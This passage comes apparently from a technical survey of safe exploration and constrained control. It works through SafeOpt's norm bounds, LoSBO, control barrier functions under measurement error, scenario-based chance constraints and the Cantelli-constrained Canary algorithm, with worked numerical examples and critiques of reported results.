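Recovery rules respond to an apparent violation, whereas safe Bayesian optimization and control barrier functions try to prevent violations by allowing only what a model predicts to be safe after subtracting a bound on the model's error. They let violations through if that bound is too small and stop making progress if it is too large.

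### A confidence band for the slack

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known safe Bayesian method. It suits a machine or controller with a few adjustable parameters and expensive trials. It uses the readings so far to predict the slack, q(x), at untried settings.

The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the slacks at settings x and x′ are correlated, and the correlation usually fades with distance. At each setting x, the model returns a mean prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which grows with distance from the tested settings. SafeOpt forms the band μ(x) ± βσ(x) and certifies settings where the lower edge is at least zero. The original version also uses a Lipschitz constant L, so that a lower edge of 1 at one setting certifies every setting within a distance of 1/L.

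The factor β determines how cautious the method is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a valid choice that a program can compute:

β = B + (R/√λ)√(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

R bounds the scale of the noise, λ is the noise variance in the model, and K contains the kernel values between tested settings. B is an upper bound on the norm of q in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions the kernel can generate. This norm is larger for functions that reach higher values or fluctuate faster. If B is valid, the band contains q at every setting after every reading with probability at least 1 − δ, so the operator does not have to divide δ among the updates.

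For a one-dimensional example, take the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and an exact reading of 1 for the slack at x = 0. Then μ(x) = exp(−x²/2), σ(x) = √(1 − exp(−x²)) and β = B. The lower edge is at least zero for

|x| ≤ √(ln(1 + 1/B²)).

With B = 2, this certifies settings up to 0.47 on either side. If the algorithm then measures at 0.47 and the reading matches the prediction, the band narrows and the certified set extends to 0.99 on that side.

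With B = 1, the first reading would certify settings up to 0.83 as safe. But a function with a norm of 2 can have a slack of 1 at x = 0 and cross the limit at 0.54, so some of those settings could be unsafe.

When readings are noisy, too large a B delays certification. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ is 1%. After one reading of 1, the lower edge at x = 0 is 0.36 with B = 2 but −0.43 with B = 10. With B = 10, it takes three readings of 1 to certify even the starting point.

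SafeOpt next tests the most uncertain of the certified settings that either might have the highest reward or could enlarge the certified set if the reading is good. The standard implementation searches a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters and probably contributed to the long running times in the comparison with LB-SGD.

### Violations from an invalid norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10, running each version 10,000 times per function. A run was safe if the function's value was above a threshold at every setting it tried. The permitted failure probability was 1%. "Final performance" measures how far the function's value at the recommended setting gets from the threshold toward the function's maximum.

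| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

On the worst function, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs with an assumed norm of 2.5 violated the constraint, whereas a 1% failure rate would allow 100. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, so the average failure rate of 0.86% over all functions does not satisfy it. An operator has only one machine, and its failure rate could be far above the average.

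The first row matters because every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of had replaced the valid β with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. On the worst function, this shortcut failed in 2,862 runs.

But a valid β requires a valid B, which is hard to find. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to derive a numerical bound on it from realistic prior knowledge. Choosing a very large B doesn't solve the problem, as the row for B = 20 shows.

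Even a correct norm is not enough to prevent violations if the kernel is wrong. Violations returned when the model assumed correlations extended four times as far as they did. The paper's figures for this test are inconsistent, with 12.57% of all runs unsafe but only 9.43% (943 in 10,000) for the worst function. Both rates are far above 1%.

### A safe set based on slopes

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), the method in the last row, removes the Gaussian process from the safety check. It relies only on the slope bound L and on a bound E on the error of any reading. A reading y at x then certifies every x′ with

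y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ 0.

The proof is that the true slack at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most L|x − x′| between x and x′. In the one-dimensional example, L = 2 is valid for every function with a norm of up to 2, so a reading of 1 with E = 0.2 certifies settings up to 0.4. The Gaussian process still determines which certified setting to try next, so a poor model can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

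At the edge of the certified set, the true slack may be zero, so noise can make a safe setting appear to violate the constraint and perhaps trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the noise bound. Every newly certified setting then has a true slack at least as large as the noise bound, so no reading there can fall below zero.

The test results favour LoSBO partly because it received a slope bound, L, computed from the true function and enlarged by 10%. In practice the operator has to find L another way, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest using physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. That is realistic for a temperature limit, but much less so for the expected cost of a neural-network policy. LoSBO also has not been proven to find the best setting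 it could safely reach.

Batch averages fit the bounded-noise assumption poorly, as with the interior-point solvers. In the running example, E must be 9.3 to cover 20 batches with 99% confidence, so a reading with an estimated slack below 9.3 would certify nothing new.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. They keep SafeOpt's band and estimate B from the readings instead. Their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings, calculates their norms, discards some of the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining one as B. A neural network's estimate of the norm keeps the method from discarding too many.

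With the paper's settings, the method can discard just under 80 functions. The theorem then gives 99% confidence that B is large enough with probability at least 90%. After we allow for errors in the band, the whole run is safe with probability at least 89%, a much weaker guarantee than SafeOpt's 99% with a valid B.

The theorem also assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the true function, which is actually fixed. The operator sets the scale of that belief by choosing the range of the random coefficients. With few readings, 500 coefficients between −1 and 1 give a typical norm of roughly 13, and doubling the range roughly doubles the norm. The method therefore still relies on a guess about B, made through the settings of the random generator,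 although the guess matters less with more readings.

In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low only twice. This is encouraging, but the test functions came from a similar random generator, which favours the method. In a separate example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt failed to find the optimum with B = 25 and tried unsafe settings with B = 1, while the new method found the optimum safely. The new method also tuned a controller for a real inverted pendulum in 30 trials without a violation.

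To handle more parameters, the method also works within small cubes around the tested points. A function often has a smaller norm within a cube than over the whole range, so the method can explore less cautiously there, and it can also use a finer grid. This version improved policies in simulated tasks with up to eight parameters. In the two largest tasks, SafeOpt's grid was too coarse for useful exploration.

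### Accepting a controlled violation rate

In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) drop both the norm and the slope bound in exchange for allowing a chosen fraction of trials to be unsafe. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, adjusts the band during the run, whereas conformal calibration of a finished policy uses a separate data set.

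The algorithm keeps a running score D. After each trial, it updates the score to

D + η(e − a),

where e is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and a is slightly below the target rate. It then chooses β so that a standard normal variable lies between −β and β with probability D. If D is zero or less, β is zero and the algorithm trusts the mean prediction without any margin. If D reaches 1, β is infinite and only the settings known to be safe at the start remain available.

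Suppose the target is 30% over 50 trials, which permits 15 violations, and η = 2. If D starts at zero, a is 0.28. The first violation raises D to 1.45, so the next trial must use a known safe setting. That safe trial lowers D to 0.90 and gives β = 1.6, and another reduces β to 0.45.

A violation can occur only while D is below 1, so D cannot exceed 1 + η(1 − a). This limits the number of violations for any true function, provided that the initial settings are safe and the slack is measured exactly. But the score counts a violation with a slack of −0.1 the same as one with a slack of −100, so the method suits film recommendations, one of its test cases, better than a machine that can break.

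With noisy readings, the algorithm counts a trial as a violation whenever the measured slack is below a positive threshold. In the running example, with 25 trials and 90% confidence, that threshold is about 7.5. A setting with a true cost of 20 is safe, but 81% of its readings would count as violations. The guarantee on the true violation rate still holds, but false violations use up most of the budget.

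In an experiment with exact readings and the wrong kernel, SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for much of the run. SAFE-BOCP stayed below 30% and reached 97.5% of the best possible reward. When SafeOpt had the right kernel and a valid norm, allowing violations gained little. SafeOpt reached about 83% with no violations, while SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% with a 10% violation target.

### Filtering each action

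Control barrier functions (CBFs) check individual actions as a system moves, instead of whole policies or settings. Despite the name, they involve no logarithm. Let x now be the state of the system, such as a robot's position and speed, and let u be the action. The state changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. An action is permitted if

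∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αh(x) ≥ 0,

for some α > 0. The first term is the rate at which h changes. It may be negative, but no lower than −αh, so h cannot fall faster than h(0)e^(−αt) and never reaches zero. On the boundary itself, h may not fall at all. The definition of a CBF requires that every state in the safe set has a permitted action.

A CBF can correct the output of any controller, including a learned policy. If the controller proposes u₀, the filter applies the action that solves

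minimize ‖u − u₀‖², subject to the condition above.

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the condition is linear in u. If u₀ satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, use a scalar example with ẋ = x + u, h(x) = 1 − x² and α = 1. The system drifts away from zero unless u pushes it back, and it is safe between −1 and 1. The condition becomes

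1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0.

At x = 0.8, u must be −0.575 or lower. If the controller outputs u₀ = 0, the filter changes it to −0.575. The state still moves towards the boundary, but at a rate of 0.225 instead of 0.8.

### When measurement error leaves no permitted action

Suppose the controller has only an estimate of x, which may be wrong by up to e. To be safe, u has to satisfy the condition at every safe state within e of the estimate.

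| Estimate of x | Largest error e | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.58 or lower |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.79 or lower |
| 0 | 0 | any |
| 0 | 0.5 | between −0.25 and 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.7 | none |

In the last row, the true state might be 0.7, which requires u ≤ −0.34, or −0.7, which requires u ≥ 0.34. No action satisfies both requirements, even though the estimate is in the middle of the safe set. This happens for any error above 0.58. Raising α to 10 would increase this threshold to 0.91 but would let the system approach the boundary faster.

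A filter can work well at first and then drive the system to a state where it permits no action. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional system that must stay outside an ellipse, with errors of up to 0.5 in each coordinate. Several runs entered a region where the robust condition had no solution.

The remedy adds a second barrier that keeps the system where a larger u always raises h. A large enough u is then safe for every state the system might be in. In simulation, the system avoided both the ellipse and the region with no solution. The proof holds for any bounded error but assumes that u can be as large as necessary, which no real motor allows.

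The remedy does not fix the scalar example either. A second barrier could keep x positive, but it would require pushing x up, while the first barrier requires pushing x down near x = 1. The theorem excludes cases where the barriers conflict in this way. The approach is better suited to avoiding an obstacle than to staying inside a narrow range.

### Measurement-robust filters in tests

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) divides earlier robust filters into two types. Point-based filters, such as the measurement-robust CBF (MR-CBF), evaluate the condition at the estimate and subtract a margin. A valid MR-CBF may not exist when the error is large. The related R-CBF and R-CBF-QP methods always produce a filter, but their margins can be too small. Set-based filters, such as the Duality CBF,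 require one action to be safe for every possible state. In front of an obstacle, they can fail to settle on going left or right.

Rober and colleagues propose a compromise, the DMR-CBF. It uses the worst case over all possible states for the part of the condition that does not depend on u, but evaluates the effect of u only at the estimate. This lets the filter choose a direction, but the direction can be wrong. In the scalar example, with an estimate of 0.1 and an error of up to 0.7, the DMR-CBF requires u ≤ −4.6. If the true state is −0.6, that action drives the system towards the boundary at −1. A check after solving for u can detect this danger, and only actions that pass the check are proven safe.

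The second method, the NMR-CBF, trains a neural network to imitate the DMR-CBF's margin, then reduces that margin wherever it is larger than necessary in simulated runs. This method has no formal guarantee. The table gives results for 1,000 simulated flights of a quadrotor around an obstacle, at an error level of 0.3.

| Filter | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time | Computing time per step |
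|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF, small margin | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| R-CBF, large margin | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| R-CBF-QP | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Duality CBF | 0% | 2% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

At an error level of 0.1, the standard CBF failed in only 0.1% of flights, so the robust versions matter mainly when errors are large.

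The NMR-CBF also guided a four-legged robot past two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and Rober and colleagues added a sideways error of 15 cm. Seven of ten trials were safe with the standard CBF, and all ten with the NMR-CBF. Ten successes are weak evidence about rare failures, because even a true failure rate of 26% would produce them about 5% of the time if the trials were independent. The filter also received error bounds set to cover both known errors, a protection it would not have if an operator underestimated the drift.

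### Exit probabilities when errors have no bound

Normally distributed errors have no upper bound, so no filter can rule out a violation. The alternative is to bound the K-step exit probability, the probability that h becomes negative at least once in K steps.

*Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (Zhao, Cai and Yin, 2026) does this for linear systems with normal noise. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such systems, supplies the state estimate x̂. The method first shrinks the safe set to allow for estimation error. For example, if h(x) = 1 − x² and the error stays below 0.1 throughout the run with probability 99%, the estimate must stay between −0.9 and 0.9. The shrunken barrier is ĥ(x̂) = 0.81 − x̂², with a maximum of M = 0.81.

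The controller must then keep the expected value of ĥ after each step at or above α times its current value, with α now between 0 and 1. The probability that the true state exits within K steps is at most

1 − (ĥ(x̂₀)/M)αᴷ + 0.01.

Random changes in the estimate lower the expected value of ĥ by their variance v, so the controller has to aim for a value of at least αĥ + v. At the centre, ĥ is at its maximum M, so α can be at most 1 − v/M. If the estimate typically jumps by 0.1 per step, v is 0.01 and α is at most 0.988. The bound on the probability of exit within 100 steps is then 72%, even for a run that starts at the centre. With jumps of 0.01, the bound is about 2%.

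The bound can be very loose because it has to cover every controller that satisfies the condition, including ones that approach the edge of the shrunken set. A controller that aimed for zero at every step would almost never let the estimate leave that set, because even with jumps of 0.1, the edge is nine standard deviations away.

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that also uses the size of the random changes in h. Let σ bound their standard deviation. For normal noise and any cut-off r > 0, the exit probability is at most

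(ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ+ξ²) e^λ + K e^(−r²/(2σ²)),

where λ = αᴷh(x₀)/r and ξ² = σ²(1 − α²ᴷ)/(r²(1 − α²)). The first term covers an accumulation of small drops in h, and the second covers single drops larger than r.

Suppose h starts at 0.8, σ is 0.02, α is 0.999 and the run lasts 100 steps. An earlier bound depends on a hard limit on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step. Kaypak and colleagues' network for h outputs values between −1 and 1, so that limit is 2 and the earlier bound is 37%. With r = 0.1, the new bound is about 1%.

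The algorithm learns both h and the system's dynamics from data and checks the condition on the learned model, but the theorem requires the condition to hold for the real system. If the learned model overestimates the expected value of h after a step, the algorithm can accept an action that violates the condition, and the 1% figure no longer applies.

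## Limiting the probability of a large cost: chance constraints

An exit probability measures how often a system fails, which its average cost may not reveal. Suppose policy A costs 20 in every episode, while policy B costs 10 in 90% of episodes and 110 in the rest. Both have a constraint value of 20, so both satisfy a limit of 25 on the mean. But if a cost above 100 destroys the machine, B destroys it in 10% of episodes and A never does.

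### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

A chance constraint separates the two policies. With a threshold ℓ and a permitted probability ε, it requires

P(cost > ℓ) ≤ ε.

The value at risk (VaR) at level ε is the smallest number that an episode's cost exceeds with probability at most ε. The chance constraint holds exactly when the VaR is at most ℓ. For policy B, the VaR is 110 at ε = 5%. At ε = 20% it is 10, because only 10% of episodes cost more than 10.

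VaR ignores how bad the worst episodes are. If B's bad episodes cost 1,010 instead of 110, its VaR at 20% would still be 10. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes. Half of B's worst 20% cost 110 and half cost 10, so its CVaR is 60, and it would rise to 510 in the more expensive case. An equivalent formula is easier to optimize:

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(0, cost − η)]/ε }.

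The minimum occurs at η = VaR.

CVaR is never below VaR, so any policy with a CVaR of at most ℓ also satisfies the chance constraint. But a CVaR limit excludes some policies that satisfy the chance constraint. With ℓ = 50 and ε = 20%, for example, policy B satisfies the chance constraint but has a CVaR of 60.

A CVaR limit may no longer be safe when CVaR is estimated from sampled costs. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a review of chance-constrained optimization, describes the number of samples needed as unknown. One problem is that the estimate is too low on average, because the algorithm chooses η to minimize it on the same batch. If costs are normally distributed, the true CVaR at 2% is 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, but with 50 episodes the estimate is the highest cost in the batch, which averages 2.25.

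### The scenario approach

The scenario approach replaces the chance constraint with ordinary constraints, one for each sample. Suppose the cost of running a machine depends on its settings x and on random conditions such as the weather. The operator samples N sets of conditions, called scenarios, and finds the settings with the highest reward among those that cost at most ℓ in every scenario.

With enough scenarios, these settings will probably also work in nearly all new conditions. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simple sufficient number. If there are k adjustable settings, the solution violates the limit with probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

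N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + k).

For 10 settings, ε = 5% and δ = one in a million, this is 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 samples. The 5% is the allowed probability of violating the constraint under future conditions, and the one in a million is the risk that the 953 samples were misleading.

High confidence requires few extra samples because δ appears only inside a logarithm. A confidence of only 99% would still require 585 samples, but halving ε doubles the number.

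A one-variable problem shows where such bounds come from. Suppose a tank must be large enough to meet a random demand. The smallest tank that covers all N sampled demands is as large as the largest sample. This tank is too small for more than 5% of future demands only if every sample fell in the lowest 95% of the demand distribution, which has probability 0.95ᴺ. With 270 samples, that probability is below one in a million.

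Here a single scenario determines the solution. A scenario is a support scenario if removing it would change the solution, and a convex problem with k variables has at most k of them. Under some technical conditions, the probability that the scenario solution violates the limit too often is then at most

Σ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1.

In the example with 10 settings, this sum drops below one in a million at N = 643, a third fewer samples than the simple formula requires. The sum is exact for convex problems that always have k support scenarios. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) notes that bounds proportional to k/N therefore cannot be improved for convex problems in general, and derives other bounds that do not depend explicitly on k.

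### Why policy learning breaks the guarantee

The cost of a neural-network policy is not a convex function of its parameters, so the number of support scenarios can exceed the number of parameters. Even if the problem were convex, the simple formula would require about 23.5 million episodes at ε = 5% for the 588,000-parameter policy from the LB-SGD experiment.

The guarantee depends on the number of support scenarios, so any known upper bound on that number can replace k. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) does this for power systems. If no bound is available in advance, the operator can solve the problem, count the support scenarios and calculate the guarantee afterwards. *Non-convex scenario optimization*, by Garatti and Campi, extends such "wait-and-judge" guarantees to non-convex problems. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) also cover decisions that come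 from a rule other than optimization, which is useful because gradient training rarely finds the exact optimum.

Counting the scenarios that affect the solution is difficult, however. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) points out that in a non-convex problem, a scenario can affect the solution even if its cost there is below the limit. So the operator cannot just count the scenarios whose cost is exactly at the limit. Checking each of 953 scenarios by removing it and retraining would take up to 953 training runs.

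The scenario approach also assumes that the samples come from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the decision. This is reasonable for weather or demand. In predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, each scenario can be a sampled sequence of outside disturbances, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) explains. But an episode in reinforcement learning depends on the policy that produced it, so once the policy changes, the old episodes are no longer samples of what the new policy would encounter.

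A small policy update can greatly change the probability of a large cost. If a CPO update changes the policy by a KL divergence of 0.01 per step, the divergence over a 100-step episode is 1. Pinsker's inequality then allows the probability of any event to change by up to 71 percentage points. This is a worst case, but it means that a 5% guarantee under the old policy gives only a weak bound for the new one.

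Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, study decisions that change the distribution of the data used to choose them. Their algorithm repeatedly deploys a decision, samples scenarios under it and solves the scenario problem to get the next decision. In each round, the usual bound ε on the violation probability holds for the new decision only under the old decision's distribution. If moving the decision by one unit changes the violation probability by at most L, the new decision's violation probability under its own distribution is at most ε plus L times the distance moved.

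Zhu and Han prove that the decisions converge with probability one if the exact update is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different decisions closer together, and the number of samples grows in proportion to the logarithm of the round number. The update is more likely to be a contraction if decisions have little effect on the data and the objective is strongly convex. In their simulation, a linear filter that blocks malicious prompts to a language model stabilized while attackers rewrote their prompts to get past it. A neural-network policy generally satisfies neither convexity nor the contraction condition, and even where both hold, decisions made before convergence may be unsafe.

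If a simulator can replay the same starting states and outside disturbances for any policy, those random inputs are valid scenarios. The samples then no longer depend on the decision, but the optimization problem is still non-convex.

### Allowing some samples to fail

The scenario solution must satisfy every sample, so it becomes more cautious as N grows. Sample-average approximation instead allows a fraction α of the samples to exceed ℓ. *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (2022) explains that the operator usually sets α below ε to compensate for the difference between the sample and the true distribution.

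The main theoretical advantage is that the guarantee can cover every decision that passes the sampled constraint, whereas the standard scenario guarantee covers only the optimal one. It also doesn't require convexity, only a bound on how fast the cost changes with the settings. But it requires many more samples. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* gives a sample size that grows as 1/(ε − α)². This is about 279,000 for the example with 10 settings, if α = 2.5% and the safety margin on each sample is 1/500 of the largest possible change in cost.

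Finding the best decision is also harder, because the algorithm must choose which samples may fail, usually with a yes-or-no variable for each one. For convex problems, the operator can instead discard some samples and solve the scenario problem with the rest. With 2,000 samples in the same example, discarding up to 25 of them (1.25%) keeps the 5% guarantee at the same confidence. Both versions still require a fixed distribution.

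### Three constraints for training a policy

Because these guarantees do not carry over, algorithms that learn policies usually estimate a measure of tail risk from each new batch and constrain that estimate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) compares three such measures.

**The indicator constraint** replaces each episode's cost with 1 if that cost exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. The average of these values estimates the violation probability p, and the constraint requires p ≤ ε. A method that constrains average cost, such as CPO, can then enforce the chance constraint without modification.

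**The CVaR constraint** requires the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes to be at most ℓ.

**The Cantelli constraint** uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of an episode's cost. If μ is below ℓ, Cantelli's inequality states that

P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

To prove it, let λ = ℓ − μ and take any u ≥ 0. If the cost is at least ℓ, then (cost − μ + u)² is at least (λ + u)². The average of that square is σ² + u², so the probability that the cost is at least ℓ is at most (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)². Setting u = σ²/λ gives the result.

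The right-hand side is at most ε when

ℓ − μ ≥ σ√(1/ε − 1).

At ε = 2%, the square root is exactly 7, so the threshold must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. In the running example, the standard deviation is 20, so the threshold must be at least 140 above the mean. The requirement is this strict because it must hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance, and no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter.

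The table compares this distance with the one that would be enough if costs were normally distributed. Its CVaR column uses the formula from *TRC*, which assumes normal costs.

| Permitted probability ε | Chance constraint, normal costs | CVaR constraint, normal costs | Cantelli constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 1.75σ | 3σ |
| 5% | 1.64σ | 2.06σ | 4.36σ |
| 2% | 2.05σ | 2.42σ | 7σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 2.67σ | 9.95σ |

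### How many episodes each estimate uses

The Cantelli constraint is cautious, but it may be easier to estimate because it uses the costs of all episodes in a batch. At ε = 2%, a batch of 100 episodes contains about two from the worst 2%, and the CVaR estimate depends almost entirely on those two. The indicator constraint also relies on rare episodes. If the true violation probability is 2%, then 13% of such batches contain no violation, and the algorithm learns nothing from them about how to prevent one.

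The same calculation applies to all three. Suppose a quantity is zero except in a fraction q of episodes, and that in those episodes it has mean m and mean square S. Its overall mean is qm and its variance is qS − q²m². The relative variance of an average over N episodes, meaning its variance divided by the square of the true mean, is therefore

(S/m²)/(qN) − 1/N.

The value of q is the violation probability p for the indicator, ε for CVaR, and f, the fraction of episodes with any cost, for the Cantelli constraint. If S/m² stays bounded, the relative variances are of order 1/(pN), 1/(εN) and 1/(fN), respectively. For the indicator, S/m² is exactly 1. With p = 2% and N = 100, its relative variance is 0.49, so the standard error is 70% of the violation probability.

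Tangri and Calliess prove the same rates for the gradients and for the slack, which is the difference between the estimate and its limit. Their proof for the slack assumes that the slack stays in proportion to the sampled quantity. At the limit, the slack is zero, so its relative variance is infinite for all three constraints. In their simplest task, as ε fell, the measured relative variance grew for the indicator and CVaR constraints but stayed flat for the Cantelli constraint.

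The advantage disappears if costs are rare. In the earlier example, where 1% of episodes end in an accident and the rest have zero cost, f is 1%. A batch of 100 episodes contains no accident 37% of the time, and the policy then passes the Cantelli constraint.

Frequent costs do not make these constraints reliable either. Suppose most episodes cost about 10, with a standard deviation of 1, but 3% cost 110. With ℓ = 100 and ε = 2%, the policy violates the chance constraint. Every episode has a cost, so f = 1, but nearly all of the variance comes from the high-cost 3%. In a batch of 100 episodes, the Cantelli constraint accepts the policy if fewer than two episodes are high-cost, which happens 19% of the time. The CVaR constraint also wrongly accepts it 19% of the time, and the indicator constraint does so 42% of the time. These errors occur because S/m² is about 21 for the squared cost, so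 100 episodes give an effective sample size of only about five.

If costs are close to normal, 100 episodes determine the standard deviation to within about 7%, compared with 70% for the indicator. But a margin of seven standard deviations is then far larger than necessary, because a normal cost exceeds that level about once in a trillion episodes. The Cantelli constraint is thus easiest to estimate when its large margin is least useful. It makes most sense for costs such as energy use, where every episode has a cost and the tail is heavier than normal but does not consist of a few isolated disasters.

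### How Canary updates a policy

Canary, the algorithm of Tangri and Calliess, puts the Cantelli constraint into CPO's trust-region update. It rewrites the constraint as

B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ 0

and separately requires μ ≤ ℓ. The separate limit is essential because B depends on the square of ℓ − μ. With ℓ = 150, σ = 20 and ε = 2%, a policy with a mean cost of 300 would have B = 19,600 − 22,500, which is negative, even though nearly all its episodes would be far over the threshold.

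CPO's predictions need a cost for each step, but the variance depends on the square of the whole episode's cost. Canary therefore tracks the total cost y before each step and assigns a step with cost c the amount c² + 2yc. For steps that cost 1, 2 and 3, these amounts are 1, 8 and 27, which add up to 36, the square of the total cost. The running total also becomes part of the state, because the effect of an action now depends on how much cost has already accumulated.

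Canary chooses each update from three tiers, and the last two are recovery steps:

1. If the trust region contains policies predicted to meet both constraints, Canary chooses the one with the highest predicted reward.
2. If it can meet the limit on the mean but not the Cantelli constraint, Canary minimizes the predicted B while keeping the predicted mean within ℓ.
3. If it cannot meet even the limit on the mean, Canary minimizes the predicted mean cost.

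The order matters because Cantelli's inequality gives no useful bound while the mean is above the threshold. As in CPO, the recovery steps ignore reward. None of the three tiers guarantees that the new policy satisfies the chance constraint.

### Canary's results

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with ε = 2% and 30 random seeds per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, with an energy threshold of 150. In PointGoal, a robot moves to a target while avoiding hazards, with a threshold of 100. IcyLake is a 4 × 4 grid where each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost, with a threshold of 5.5.

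The comparison included unconstrained PPO, CPO with the indicator constraint, and two methods with a CVaR constraint, CPPO and CVaR-CPO. CPPO combines PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, while CVaR-CPO uses a trust region and a critic that predicts the distribution of costs. A seed counts as safe in the table if its average violation probability over the second half of training was at most 2%.

| Method | EcoAnt: safe seeds | EcoAnt: reward | PointGoal: safe seeds | PointGoal: reward | IcyLake: safe seeds | IcyLake: reward |
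|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 100% | 81 | 87% | 4.0 | 87% | 0.67 |
| CPO, indicator | 0% | 203 | 0% | 12.1 | 7% | 0.96 |
| CVaR-CPO | 0% | 123 | 87% | 6.4 | 53% | 0.93 |
| CPPO | 3% | 48 | 47% | 7.3 | 0% | 1.0 |
| PPO | 0% | 1,321 | 0% | 69.0 | 0% | 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest average violation probability on every task, at 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, but it gave up reward to achieve this. On EcoAnt it earned 81, compared with 203 for CPO, whose average violation probability was 3.0%, only one percentage point over the limit. With a stricter setting, CPO might have met the limit and still earned more than Canary, but the published comparison does not include such a run.

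On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had the same share of safe seeds as Canary and a higher average reward, although the difference in reward is within the noise. The 87% figures mean that four of Canary's 30 seeds were unsafe on each of the two tasks. On IcyLake, the spread between seeds implies that at least one had a violation probability above 5%. The score is an average over half the run, so even a run that counts as safe may have included unsafe policies.

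The test design favored the Cantelli constraint in one way and CPPO in another. At each threshold, some policy could satisfy the Cantelli constraint, so the tests left out problems where only a less cautious constraint has a solution. CPPO was the only method whose settings came from a search, but none of the settings tried on EcoAnt met the limit, and on IcyLake all 12 led to violation probabilities between 32% and 37%.

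Every seed on EcoAnt and PointGoal ended up violating Canary's Cantelli constraint. The threshold was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, instead of the required seven. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 2.6% on EcoAnt and 3.8% on PointGoal. Most of these policies still satisfied the chance constraint because the inequality is so conservative. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds met the Cantelli constraint with some margin.

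The same measurements show why it is risky to assume that costs are normally distributed. If they were, the violation probability would be around 10⁻⁹ on EcoAnt, where the threshold was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, and around 10⁻⁷ on PointGoal, where it was 5.0. The actual rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher. *TRC* assumes normal costs. At ε = 2%, its formula would accept a threshold only 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, where Cantelli's inequality permits a violation probability of up to 14.6%.

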